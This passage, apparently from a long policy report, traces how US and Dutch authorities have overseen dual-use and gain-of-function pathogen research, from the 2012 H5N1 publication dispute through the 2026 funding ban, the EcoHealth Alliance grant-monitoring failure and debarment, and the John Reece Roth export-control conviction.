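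Virologists had a strong argument against calling the papers a recipe, which was that following one takes skill. Gottron and Shea note that repeating the experiments would take technical knowledge beyond what the papers contained. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that funded the work, called nature "the most dangerous bioterrorist" because wild viruses were changing all the time. Osterholm answered that nobody could take the information back once it was out.

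### The Dutch export licence

The dispute in the Netherlands did not depend on who had funded the research. In March 2012 Henk Bleker, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, thought the government could stop Fouchier's paper by refusing an export licence, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. Sending the manuscript to *Science* meant exporting controlled technical information to the United States. European rules exempt basic scientific research, but officials decided this study did not qualify.

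Fouchier told CIDRAP, a news service run by the University of Minnesota centre that Osterholm directs, "We simply will never apply for an export permit". CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes him as not wanting to create a precedent. Publishing without a licence could have brought up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April.

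Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. It ruled that making the virus airborne was a "practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. The court also said that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling in 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case. Slides posted by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2021) date the judgment to June 22, while Arms Control Law gives July 15. The appeal left no court judgment on whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper. Arms Control Law reports that Dutch officials believed the case had vindicated their approach.

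Through the licence, the Dutch government could have stopped the paper with the threat of prison, which HHS could not do. But it used this power only after the work was complete and other scientists had heard the results, and it then approved publication.

### The 2012 policy

The board's 2007 framework was meant to catch such projects earlier by asking researchers and their institutions to look for dangerous results as a project developed. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the framework had still received no official response when the influenza papers arrived.

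The White House released its first government-wide policy on dual-use research on March 29, 2012. The policy covered research that used any of fifteen listed pathogens and toxins and that officials could reasonably expect to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. If a project also met the definition of dual-use research of concern, the funding agency had to weigh its risks and benefits and work with the researcher or institution on a risk mitigation plan, a funder-approved document that sets out how scientists will run the project and share its results. The agency could make the plan a term of a new award. For a project already under way, it could try to amend the award or ask the researcher to follow the plan voluntarily.

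If the plan did not reduce the risk enough, the agency was to consider three further steps:

1. **Ask for voluntary redaction.** This was what HHS had tried with the influenza papers, and the policy did not create a way of sharing the missing details.
2. **Classify the research.** This was consistent with Directive 189. It would do little about results that scientists had already presented at a conference, and American secrecy rules would probably have had little hold over a laboratory in Rotterdam.
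3. **End the funding.** A researcher who lost a grant would still have the results and could still publish them.

All three steps are weak once an experiment has produced a dangerous result. They are more effective at the proposal stage, when the scientist has no result to publish and still needs the money. Epstein concludes that the policy would have caught both influenza projects if it had existed when the teams applied. He also notes that it set no higher standard for research that might start a pandemic than for other work on its list.

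In February 2013 HHS issued a stricter framework for experiments that might make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air. One of its conditions for funding was that researchers expected to share the information broadly. HHS had found that it could not manage partial secrecy, so it decided not to pay for these experiments if the results would need to stay secret. This avoided the problem of redaction, but officials still had to predict the results.

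### What a plan asked about publication

*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that the 2012 policy and a second one in 2014 both required plans to cover the communication of results as well as the conduct of the research. A plan had to describe the risks and what the institution was doing about them. It could also specify where and how the scientists would present the work, what they would include, when they would publish it and, possibly, how widely they would distribute it.

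These questions also allowed for steps milder than redaction. Authors could add an explanation of a study's benefits and safety measures, as the board had asked the influenza teams to do, or delay a paper until health officials were ready. Participants at the WHO meeting had wanted a communications plan of this kind, so that the public would understand why the research mattered before the papers appeared.

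If a plan gave an agency the right to review manuscripts for security, the university could lose the fundamental research exclusion, as it could under a disclosure clause in a defence contract. Gottron and Shea warned that the 2012 policy might therefore bring export controls into university biology. A plan that settled the form of publication without giving the agency a veto was probably easier for a university to accept, but the policy did not specify how much control an agency could exercise before its grantees lost the exclusion.

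### Institutions take over, and the 2024 rules

The September 2014 policy made universities responsible for much of the oversight. An institution that received federal life-science money and worked with any of the fifteen agents had to set up a review committee. The committee identified projects of concern, made sure each had a risk mitigation plan and checked the plans regularly. *History of Research Oversight Policies*, from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says the government gave institutions this role because they know their own laboratories best. Three weeks later the White House paused funding for some of the riskiest influenza and coronavirus experiments, but the institutional rules continued to apply.

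This arrangement improved on the clause in Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant, which left him to guess alone which results the NSA would consider sensitive. Biologists had a list of agents and effects, and a committee to help them judge. However, the committee's members worked for the scientist's own institution, which wanted the grant.

In May 2024 the White House merged the earlier policies into one and covered many more agents. It divided the research into two categories: dual-use research of concern, and work on pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic. The NIH (2025) explained how it would apply the policy to its grants:

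1. Researchers would assess their own work when they applied and throughout the project.
2. The institution's committee would decide which category it belonged to, if any, and help to write a risk–benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
3. The NIH would have to approve the plan before the work could begin or continue. HHS would also review projects in the pandemic category.
4. The NIH would write the relevant terms into the award.
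5. The institution would report once a year on dual-use projects and twice a year on pandemic ones, and would tell the NIH about any failure to comply.

The plan thus became a full grant condition. In *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, West and Bohn (2025), a compliance director at COGR and a university safety director, expected a "substantial increase" in the number of projects that committees would have to examine. The NIH only "strongly encouraged" institutions to do the same for work without federal money.

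The NIH planned to start applying the 2024 policy on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and the NIH withdrew its notice implementing the policy on May 7. A July 2026 policy has since replaced these rules, so there was almost no chance to see whether plans approved under the 2024 policy worked.

### How often officials changed or withheld results

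In its first review under the 2012 policy, the NIH examined 785 projects that used the listed agents and designated ten of them, about 1.3%, as dual-use research of concern. Seven involved influenza, and the other three involved the bacteria that cause anthrax, plague and botulism. The NIH agreed on precautions with the researchers for each project, but this doesn't show whether anyone had to change a paper.

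NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. This count includes every project the policies might apply to, and probably only a small share needed a plan. Agencies had to report regularly to the White House on how many projects were of concern and what precautions they were taking, but HHS did not publish this information. In January 2026, GAO recommended that HHS publish more information. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but it promised more openness under the next policy.

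There seems to be no public count of papers that scientists altered, delayed or abandoned because of a mitigation plan. According to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014), the board had ruled on only two cases by 2014, the 1918 virus and H5N1. It recommended redaction in one of them, then reversed its decision.

Fouchier's paper may still have left out some findings. The board advised the authors not to include any further information that would help someone make a virus both highly dangerous and easily spread. Osterholm wrote that Fouchier had told the March meeting about such a finding, and expected it to come back to the board as another manuscript. This advice probably had more influence than the board's first request for redaction, because it concerned material that the authors had not yet submitted to a journal.

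### Who should judge the risk

Virologists and biosecurity specialists largely agreed that officials should review risky work before it starts, but they disagreed about who should conduct the reviews and whether anyone could do them well. Tom Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre in Baltimore, thought early review was fairer to scientists, their institutions and the journals than a dispute over a finished manuscript.

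Keim complained that the 2012 policy did not require review by people with no stake in the research. The NIH had funded the influenza projects, ran the board that judged them, and funded many of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending the NIH, but said he had voted to publish both papers because he thought it was right. Fauci called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous". The 2013 framework partly addressed Keim's complaint by moving the final review from the NIH to HHS, though the NIH is part of HHS.

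The difficulty of predicting dangerous results is harder to fix. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations accidentally made a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination, which raised fears that someone might do the same with smallpox. Officials reading the proposal would have seen a fertility study. Mousepox was also not on the 2012 list, so the policy might have missed the project even after the surprising result. Scientists who defended the influenza experiments argued in 2014 that unexpected results make risk–benefit analysis unreliable. Their argument supports reviewing projects as they proceed, as the 2024 policy intended, at least as well as it supports leaving them alone.

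Virologists also worry that careful reviewers will discourage useful research. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argued in 2025 that cautious officials and public hostility after COVID-19 were deterring studies of how H5N1 might evolve, just as the virus was spreading among American dairy cattle. GAO counted 41 human cases linked to dairy herds by December 2025. The NIH's figures would not show this effect, because virologists who avoid the subject for this reason never submit a proposal.

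## Funding pauses and bans for gain-of-function research

If a funder's refusal to pay stops an experiment, there are no results to redact or classify. Refusal can also prevent a virus from escaping from the laboratory that would have made it, which secrecy cannot do. But officials have to judge the experiment before anyone knows what it would find, and they rarely learn afterwards whether they judged well.

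When the US government has refused to fund research because of its dangers, the research has mainly been gain-of-function work, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of this work is routine, such as adapting a human virus to mice so that scientists can test a vaccine. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people. The government paused funding for some of these in 2014, reviewed them one at a time from 2017, and announced a ban in 2026.

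### The pause of October 2014

Several safety lapses at federal laboratories came to light in the summer of 2014. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it had sent another laboratory a sample contaminated with H5N1. A scientist also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

On October 17 the White House stopped new federal funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that had caused deadly outbreaks in people. The White House also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it.

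The pause affected 18 NIH projects. An agency's head could exempt work urgently needed to protect public health or national security, and the NIH exempted seven of them. Some of the exempted researchers were adapting the MERS virus to mice, which do not normally catch it, so that they could test treatments.

The projects that stayed paused did not necessarily lose their funding. *Research Reviews*, from the HHS emergency preparedness office (ASPR), describes two of them. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, and the NIH had funded them under terms that let it add special conditions. During the pause, the NIH moved the money to other research within the same awards. The laboratories could not do particular experiments for several years but could keep their staff.

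Officials wanted to use the pause to work out how risky the experiments were. The risks are still difficult to calculate and scientists still disagree about the benefits, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). In May 2016 the NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight.

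The NIH also had to decide which projects the pause covered. In mid-2016, a committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China and let it go ahead. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes members privately debating whether the proposal needed stricter scrutiny, then relying on assumptions instead of checking further. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group hostile to this research, so its judgement of the committee calls for some caution, though the committee's members did work for the agency whose grants they were judging.

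### Four reviews under the 2017 framework

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals case by case. Its new framework covered research that officials reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". This meant a pathogen that scientists had made better able to spread or cause disease, and that was likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. Unmodified natural viruses did not count, and the framework excluded surveillance and vaccine development.

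A proposal went through five steps:

1. Outside scientists reviewed its merit for the NIH.
2. The funding institute decided whether the proposal met the definition. In practice this was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had funded the ferret experiments.
3. If it did, the institute referred it to HHS with a risk–benefit analysis and a risk mitigation plan.
4. An HHS review group judged it against a list of criteria. These included whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well, and whether the researchers would communicate the results responsibly.
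5. The institute made the final decision and wrote any conditions into the award.

The HHS group reviewed four projects before the framework ended:

| Referred | Project | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes; NIAID released the money in 2019 and its support has since ended |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread between mammals | Acceptable with changes; NIAID released the money in 2019 and its support ended in August 2020 |
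| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | HHS rejected the parts involving enhanced pathogens; the NIH funded the rest until March 2021 |
| 2024 | Not public | HHS rejected the part involving enhanced pathogens; the NIH funded nothing |

The two projects from 2018 were the two that the pause had interrupted. One came from Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose ferret paper had appeared in *Nature* six years earlier. The review group found no safer method that would work as well, and suggested changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. NIAID made these changes conditions of the awards. Together, the pause and the review delayed the experiments by more than four years, after which they continued in an altered form.

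The public knows least about the project that HHS rejected in 2024. ASPR does not release details of the proposal because the NIH did not fund it. Withholding them protects the applicants' ideas and avoids advertising a dangerous experiment, but prevents outsiders from judging whether the refusal was sensible. HHS also did not publish the names of its reviewers.

The definition partly explains why only four projects were referred in about six years. A pathogen had to be dangerous in two ways at once, so an experiment that made a mild virus spread faster might not count. The pool was also small, since only eleven projects remained under the pause after the exemptions. Some of these grants probably ended during the three-year pause, and others may have fallen outside the new definition.

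NIAID may also have referred few projects because it missed some dangerous ones. HHS could review only what NIAID sent it, and NIAID wanted to fund good influenza research. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that HHS had given funding agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", so officials could apply the phrase inconsistently. Applicants and NIH staff could also drop a worrying experiment early and avoid a referral, which would be a success for the framework that didn't appear in the figures. The number of referrals therefore can't show whether scientists proposed little dangerous research or NIAID missed some of it.

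### The 2025 order and the suspended grants

President Trump's order of May 5, 2025 replaced case-by-case review with a general suspension. It told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. Funding everywhere else was to be suspended until the White House issued a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025), which followed the missed deadlines, reported that some opponents of the research were disappointed that the order did not ban it immediately, as an earlier draft reportedly had.

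On June 18 the NIH announced that it would terminate or suspend projects "meeting the definition" in the order, including collaborations that it did not fund. In July it suspended about 40 projects. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted more than 40, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis.

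Few people on either side of the debate were thinking of tuberculosis. The bacterium spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause a sudden outbreak. However, the order's definition included making an agent resistant to useful treatments, and the NIH had flagged twelve of the tuberculosis awards for that reason. Most of the suspended studies used ordinary techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist drugs, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Researchers need this knowledge to design better drugs. According to Treatment Action Group, some of the projects aimed to weaken the bacterium.

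NIH staff had left some of these projects off the list. Treatment Action Group cites a *Washington Post* report that Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, overrode agency experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they considered safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reprints a post in which the NIH defended the decision. The post says that NIAID staff identified the projects that could fall under the definition, then "inappropriately made an assessment" and shortened the list, and that Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

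The two accounts agree on the main facts but disagree about whether the staff should have used their judgement. The NIH's notice in June supports the staff, because the NIH said it would suspend projects that met the definition, and someone has to assess a project to know whether it does. Memoli had a reasonable case for pausing first and assessing later if the pause was going to be short. But the NIH had not lifted the pause more than a year later, and in July 2025 Memoli had already flagged another 172 awards to the White House for possible suspension.

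The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) led a letter complaining that the NIH had halted experiments that tuberculosis researchers had performed safely for more than 40 years. ASM and Treatment Action Group speak for people who do this research or want more of it. Reason, which has no such interest, reported that even critics of gain-of-function research faulted the list for including bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public.

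### What the July 2026 policy bans

The White House dated its new policy July 20, 2026, and released it eight days later. It replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 rules. Under the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not fund research on a biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes, and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences":

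1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
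6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

These are almost word for word the seven effects in the 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern. That policy applied only to experiments with one of fifteen listed agents, and it usually led to a risk mitigation plan. The 2026 policy covers any microbe or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, and the government will not fund experiments that fall under it.

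Officials must therefore rely mostly on the phrase about societal consequences to separate dangerous research from ordinary microbiology. A laboratory that grows tuberculosis bacteria with a new antibiotic to see which mutants survive, for example, is deliberately producing resistance, the third outcome on the list. Whether the government can fund the project depends on whether the resistant strain could seriously harm public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. A reviewer who considered how slowly tuberculosis spreads and which other drugs treat it would probably approve the project. A stricter reviewer could imagine the strain escaping and spreading among people whom doctors then struggled to treat. Under a footnote in the policy, officials should weigh any contribution to new medicines against the possible harm, but the policy gives no method for doing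 so.

### Independent review

Research that "could potentially" have one of the seven outcomes, with serious consequences, goes to a new independent review body rather than being banned automatically. This body serves every federal funding agency. The scientist first assesses the proposal with a committee at the university and attests to the result in writing. If an agency is interested in funding the work, the scientist and committee prepare a full risk–benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The review body then makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days. In a declared health or agricultural emergency, or for work critical to national security, officials can ask for an answer within 30 days.

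The 90-day review period is a target, and if the reviewers miss it, the applicant has no funding for the project while waiting. Under the NSF's 1980 clause, by contrast, Leonard Adleman could publish if the government failed to answer within 60 days.

The new body addresses the complaint that the NIH judged research it wanted to fund. Its members must have no conflicts of interest and will be publicly named, and it must report its recommendations every year. According to 虎嗅网, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer be able to mark their own homework. The members will come from biology, medicine, law enforcement and national security. Some may be government officials, so the body will be independent of the funding agencies but not of the government.

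Under the earlier policies, a risk mitigation plan explained how scientists would do risky work safely. Under the current policy, it sets out changes to the experiments that will keep them out of the banned category. The definition excludes plans for carrying out even *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, yet elsewhere the policy lets agencies fund potential cases after review. Presumably an agency should fund them only once the plan has removed any doubt about whether they fall in the banned category, but a university reading both passages could easily be confused.

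### Publication, computer models and foreign partners

The policy contains very little about finished papers. If a journal asks authors to identify covered research, they must describe their precautions, the status of the review and any limits on information that came with the funding. Journals "should consider" their own procedures for such papers, and editors "could consider" stricter review. The government has no general right to read manuscripts before publication and does not set a waiting period.

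Individual plans can go further, with safeguards that may include telling journal publishers about a paper before submitting it and unspecified "other information sharing management". The new policy leaves the export rules unchanged, so a university might lose its fundamental research exclusion if its plan gave an agency a veto over publication, as could have happened under the influenza policies. Universities must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or laboratory safety.

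The policy's definition of harmful consequences includes an "information hazard", so an agency could also refuse to fund an experiment because of what the results would teach other people. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary for the public, says the policy is not intended to impede the publication of research. That is consistent with a policy that relies on preventing dangerous results from being produced.

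Purely computational research, such as using software to design a new form of a virus, remains eligible for funding unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes making the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group of agencies to monitor developments where artificial intelligence meets biology. For now, a funded team could apparently design a worrying virus on a computer and publish the design, leaving the laboratory work to someone with other funding.

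Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a country of concern, or research anywhere outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern, however harmless the subject. In other countries, if the work could reasonably threaten public health or security and the country's oversight is inadequate, the agency must assess the threat and the institution's own safeguards before funding it. These rules cover research abroad, so they do not by themselves exclude a Chinese student from an American laboratory, the kind of contact that worried Corson's panel in 1982.

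### Where the new rules stand

The government had 90 days to establish the review body, so the deadline was October 18, 2026, if the count starts from the policy's date. In early December, ASPR's page on reviews still described the body in the future tense. According to the page, the body will operate through a federally funded research and development centre, an outside organisation that does long-term work for the government, and ASPR will give details later. ASPR had not posted any reviews.

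The policy gives agencies two different deadlines for publishing guidance. Its implementation section sets a limit of 120 days, which matches the mid-November date that CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave as the expected start of the policy. Its opening section allows 180 days, until January 16, 2027. No agency appears to have published its guidance by early December, so the agencies have missed the first deadline but not yet the second.

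The delay matters most to the researchers whose grants the NIH suspended in 2025. The NIH said in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that these projects would stay paused until the guidance and the review body were both in place. A temporary pause from July 2025 has therefore lasted about seventeen months. The NIH has since suspended several more studies, and some of the halted projects do not use pathogens but examine antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to fight viruses.

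### Arguments over the ban

The case for refusing funds is strongest for experiments that could start a pandemic. An accident could kill people in countries that had no say in the research, and no penalty on the university could undo that. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has moved from Harvard to Stanford, has argued for years that this risk justifies tighter controls and that safer experiments can answer many of the same questions. In 2025 the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that he cautiously supported Trump's order. If only four projects in six years needed review under the 2017 framework, a narrow ban would interrupt very little science.

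There is also a good argument for dropping the list of agents. The Australian team that accidentally made a vaccine-resistant mousepox virus in 2001 was not working on a listed pathogen. Under the new policy, an American team with the same unexpected result would have to stop, and tell its university and funding agency within 24 hours if the work might meet the definition.

The epidemiologist Lipsitch is less happy with the wording. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Recent history supports this. NIH staff read the 2017 definition narrowly and referred four projects, whereas Memoli read the 2025 definition broadly and suspended about forty. Like the 2025 order, the new policy covers broad outcomes, but its test of consequences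 is so vague that a lenient official could approve almost anything.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on" all infectious disease research. Gronvall points out that researchers often do experiments because they can't predict the results. A scientist who has to certify in advance that nothing dangerous will happen, and who could be penalized with the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years, may prefer a safer subject.

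The other main objection is that the ban will leave the country less prepared for natural outbreaks. CIDRAP reports that ASM expects the ban to impede the response to future outbreaks, and that ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. The experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) have a similar concern. Drug developers routinely grow a virus in the presence of a new treatment to learn how resistance arises, and the ban could cover this work if officials read it broadly. The policy does allow the development of essential medical products and offers fast reviews in an emergency, but those reviews come too late for research that takes years.

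This objection is much stronger for the tuberculosis projects than for experiments that make bird flu spread through the air. Even in 2012, a minority of the NSABB doubted that the bird flu findings would help surveillance much. A policy that banned the most dangerous influenza and coronavirus experiments and left research on bacteria to ordinary safety committees would have satisfied many people who now oppose this one.

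### Private money and foreign laboratories

The White House acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. A company or foundation that takes no federal money can still pay for such research, subject to other rules such as the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain dangerous pathogens regardless of funding. The government strongly encourages but does not require laboratories without federal funds to follow procedures like the policy's, and it warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal money later.

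Universities that receive federal life-science money must also look for dangerous research funded from other sources and report it to their main funding agency once a year. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University described a coronavirus made by combining parts of two strains. NIAID officials complained that they had not heard about the experiments in advance, and the university replied that it had paid for them itself. The government would learn of such work from an annual report, possibly months after it was finished. The policy encourages universities to prevent such research but does not require them to.

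American rules have even less influence abroad. The policy calls for every country to stop this research, whoever funds it, but provides no means of persuading them. Withdrawing American money also reduces oversight, because a funder can inspect records and set safety conditions only while the laboratory wants its grants. The work may stop if the laboratory cannot afford it without the grant. Otherwise it continues, and the Americans know less about it. Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam could repeat its ferret experiments with Dutch or European money. It might then need a Dutch export licence to publish the results, but the Dutch government granted one last time.

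## Monitoring and penalties for breach

Funders usually depend on recipients to report their own breaches of grant conditions. This arrangement failed badly with a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how animal viruses come to infect people.

### The threshold in EcoHealth's award

In May 2014 NIAID, the NIH institute that had funded the ferret experiments, gave EcoHealth a five-year grant to study bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The grant became famous because the origin of Covid-19 is disputed, but it is also an unusually well-documented case of a funder trying to enforce a safety condition.

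In May 2016 NIAID suspected from EcoHealth's second annual report that some of the work fell under the 2014 funding pause, and gave it 15 days to explain. EcoHealth replied that its hybrid viruses, built from parts of different coronaviruses, were very unlikely to be dangerous. It offered to stop work and tell NIAID if any of them grew unexpectedly well. On July 7 NIAID accepted that the pause did not apply and required EcoHealth to do what it had offered.

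HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) reproduces the grant term. If a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain (a difference of more than "1 log"), EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send the data to NIAID and to the Wuhan institute's safety committee.

A threshold like this lets officials fund the work without predicting its results and step in only if something unexpected happens. But someone has to measure the growth, recognise the breach and report it, and here the laboratory that did the measuring had no direct agreement with the NIH.

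The term also did not specify how or when to measure growth. NIAID left it out of the May 2017 award notice by mistake, then restored it in June 2018 in a weaker form. EcoHealth now had to notify NIAID "immediately", and HHS might have to review further work, but the notice no longer told EcoHealth to stop. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) reports no evidence that NIAID had explained how quickly or in what way EcoHealth should give notice. It dates the term's first appearance in the award to July 22, 2016, whereas HHS cites a revised notice of November 30. Both notices may have contained it.

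### A report nearly two years late

EcoHealth's report to the NIH on the grant's fifth year was due by the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started it in the NIH's online system in July 2019 but did not submit it until August 3, 2021. NIH staff should have followed up within 30 days of the deadline, but the Office of Inspector General found no sign that anyone did so before July 2021.

During those two years the NIH was already in a dispute with EcoHealth over the same grant. It ended the grant on April 24, 2020, "for convenience", which was not a valid ground under the rules, and did not tell EcoHealth that it could appeal. EcoHealth appealed anyway. On July 8 the NIH reinstated the grant and immediately suspended it. The NIH also gave EcoHealth two new grants that year, in June and September.

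When the report finally arrived, NIH reviewers concluded that one of the hybrid viruses had probably passed the threshold. EcoHealth replied in October 2021 that it had already described this experiment in its fourth-year report, in April 2018. The NIH did not accept an annual report as immediate notice, and the auditors agreed. NIH experts also compared the two reports and thought they more likely described different experiments.

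To settle the question, the NIH asked EcoHealth in November 2021 for the Wuhan institute's original notebooks and electronic files. EcoHealth had no copies, so it forwarded the request to the institute and heard nothing. A second request in January 2022 had the same result. In August 2022 the NIH ended the Wuhan institute's share of the grant. HHS had still not received the notebooks when it made its final decision in January 2025.

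EcoHealth's defence also reflects badly on the NIH, because if the experiments were the same, the NIH had held the results since April 2018. Democratic staff on the House coronavirus subcommittee thought the growth in both reports arguably exceeded the threshold, but the NIH does not seem to have questioned the earlier figures when it received them.

EcoHealth staff met people from their partner, the Wuhan institute, at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, and travelled to Wuhan at least once a year. However, EcoHealth's agreement with the institute lacked a clause, required by federal rules, giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. Even with that clause, EcoHealth would have had little means of enforcing access in China once the institute stopped cooperating.

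### Suspension and debarment

HHS suspended the Wuhan institute in July 2023 and, after receiving no reply, debarred it that September for ten years. On May 15, 2024, HHS suspended EcoHealth and proposed debarment. Six days later it did the same to EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak (*Action Referral Memorandum for Dr. Peter Daszak*, 2024).

HHS made its final decision to debar EcoHealth Alliance on January 17, 2025. The five-year term includes the earlier suspension, so EcoHealth cannot receive federal grants or contracts through May 14, 2029, unless an agency head makes an exception (HHS, *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc*, 2025). HHS also debarred Peter Daszak for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

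HHS counted the failure to report the virus's growth among its reasons, but much of its case concerned paperwork and honesty. EcoHealth blamed the late report on being locked out of the online system. System logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021. Daszak had also written in an October 2021 email that EcoHealth assumed it did not need to file the report once the NIH had renewed the grant. HHS could prove these points from its own files, but it could not prove what had happened in the Wuhan laboratory without the notebooks.

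EcoHealth dismissed Daszak on January 6, 2025. It also offered to appoint an independent monitor and give up research on genetically engineered viruses. The HHS official who decided the case replied that the changes had come too late to seem genuine. EcoHealth had three other NIH grants when HHS suspended it, so it lost far more than the grant in dispute. It has since closed, and in April 2025 Daszak and former colleagues started another nonprofit.

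This was a severe penalty, but it came more than five years after the experiment. The original grant condition was supposed to stop such work as soon as the result appeared.

The funder's own staff were not always neutral. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty* (2026) announced that a former NIAID employee had admitted conspiring to evade public-records laws. ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* identifies him as David Morens and reports that prosecutors accused him of hiding messages, including some about reviving a coronavirus grant. Emails released by Congress suggest that the grantee was EcoHealth, according to CBS News. Morens's plea is a reason to have someone other than the funding institute check compliance, though it does not show that anyone at NIAID ignored the growth threshold.

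### John Reece Roth and the Air Force data

Breaking a grant condition is not usually a crime. It can be one when the condition repeats a legal duty, as in the case of John Reece Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee.

Roth was an expert on plasmas, which are electrically charged gases. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company with roots in the university, won an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices that could help steer military drones by changing the airflow over their wings. Roth worked on the project through a subcontract. The Air Force treated the technical data as export-controlled, so foreign nationals could not see them without government permission, even on campus. These restrictions also meant Roth could not rely on the fundamental research exclusion.

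Roth nevertheless allowed two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted data or equipment. In 2006 he also took project documents on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him about the rules. While there, he had another document emailed to him through a Chinese professor's account.

In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts of exporting defence articles or services without a licence. In 2009 the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Roth argued on appeal that the data were not defence articles and that the jury should have had to find that he knew they were on the government's munitions list. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the conviction in January 2011, holding that prosecutors had to show he knew his conduct was unlawful but did not have to show he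 knew the data were on the list. He went to prison in January 2012.

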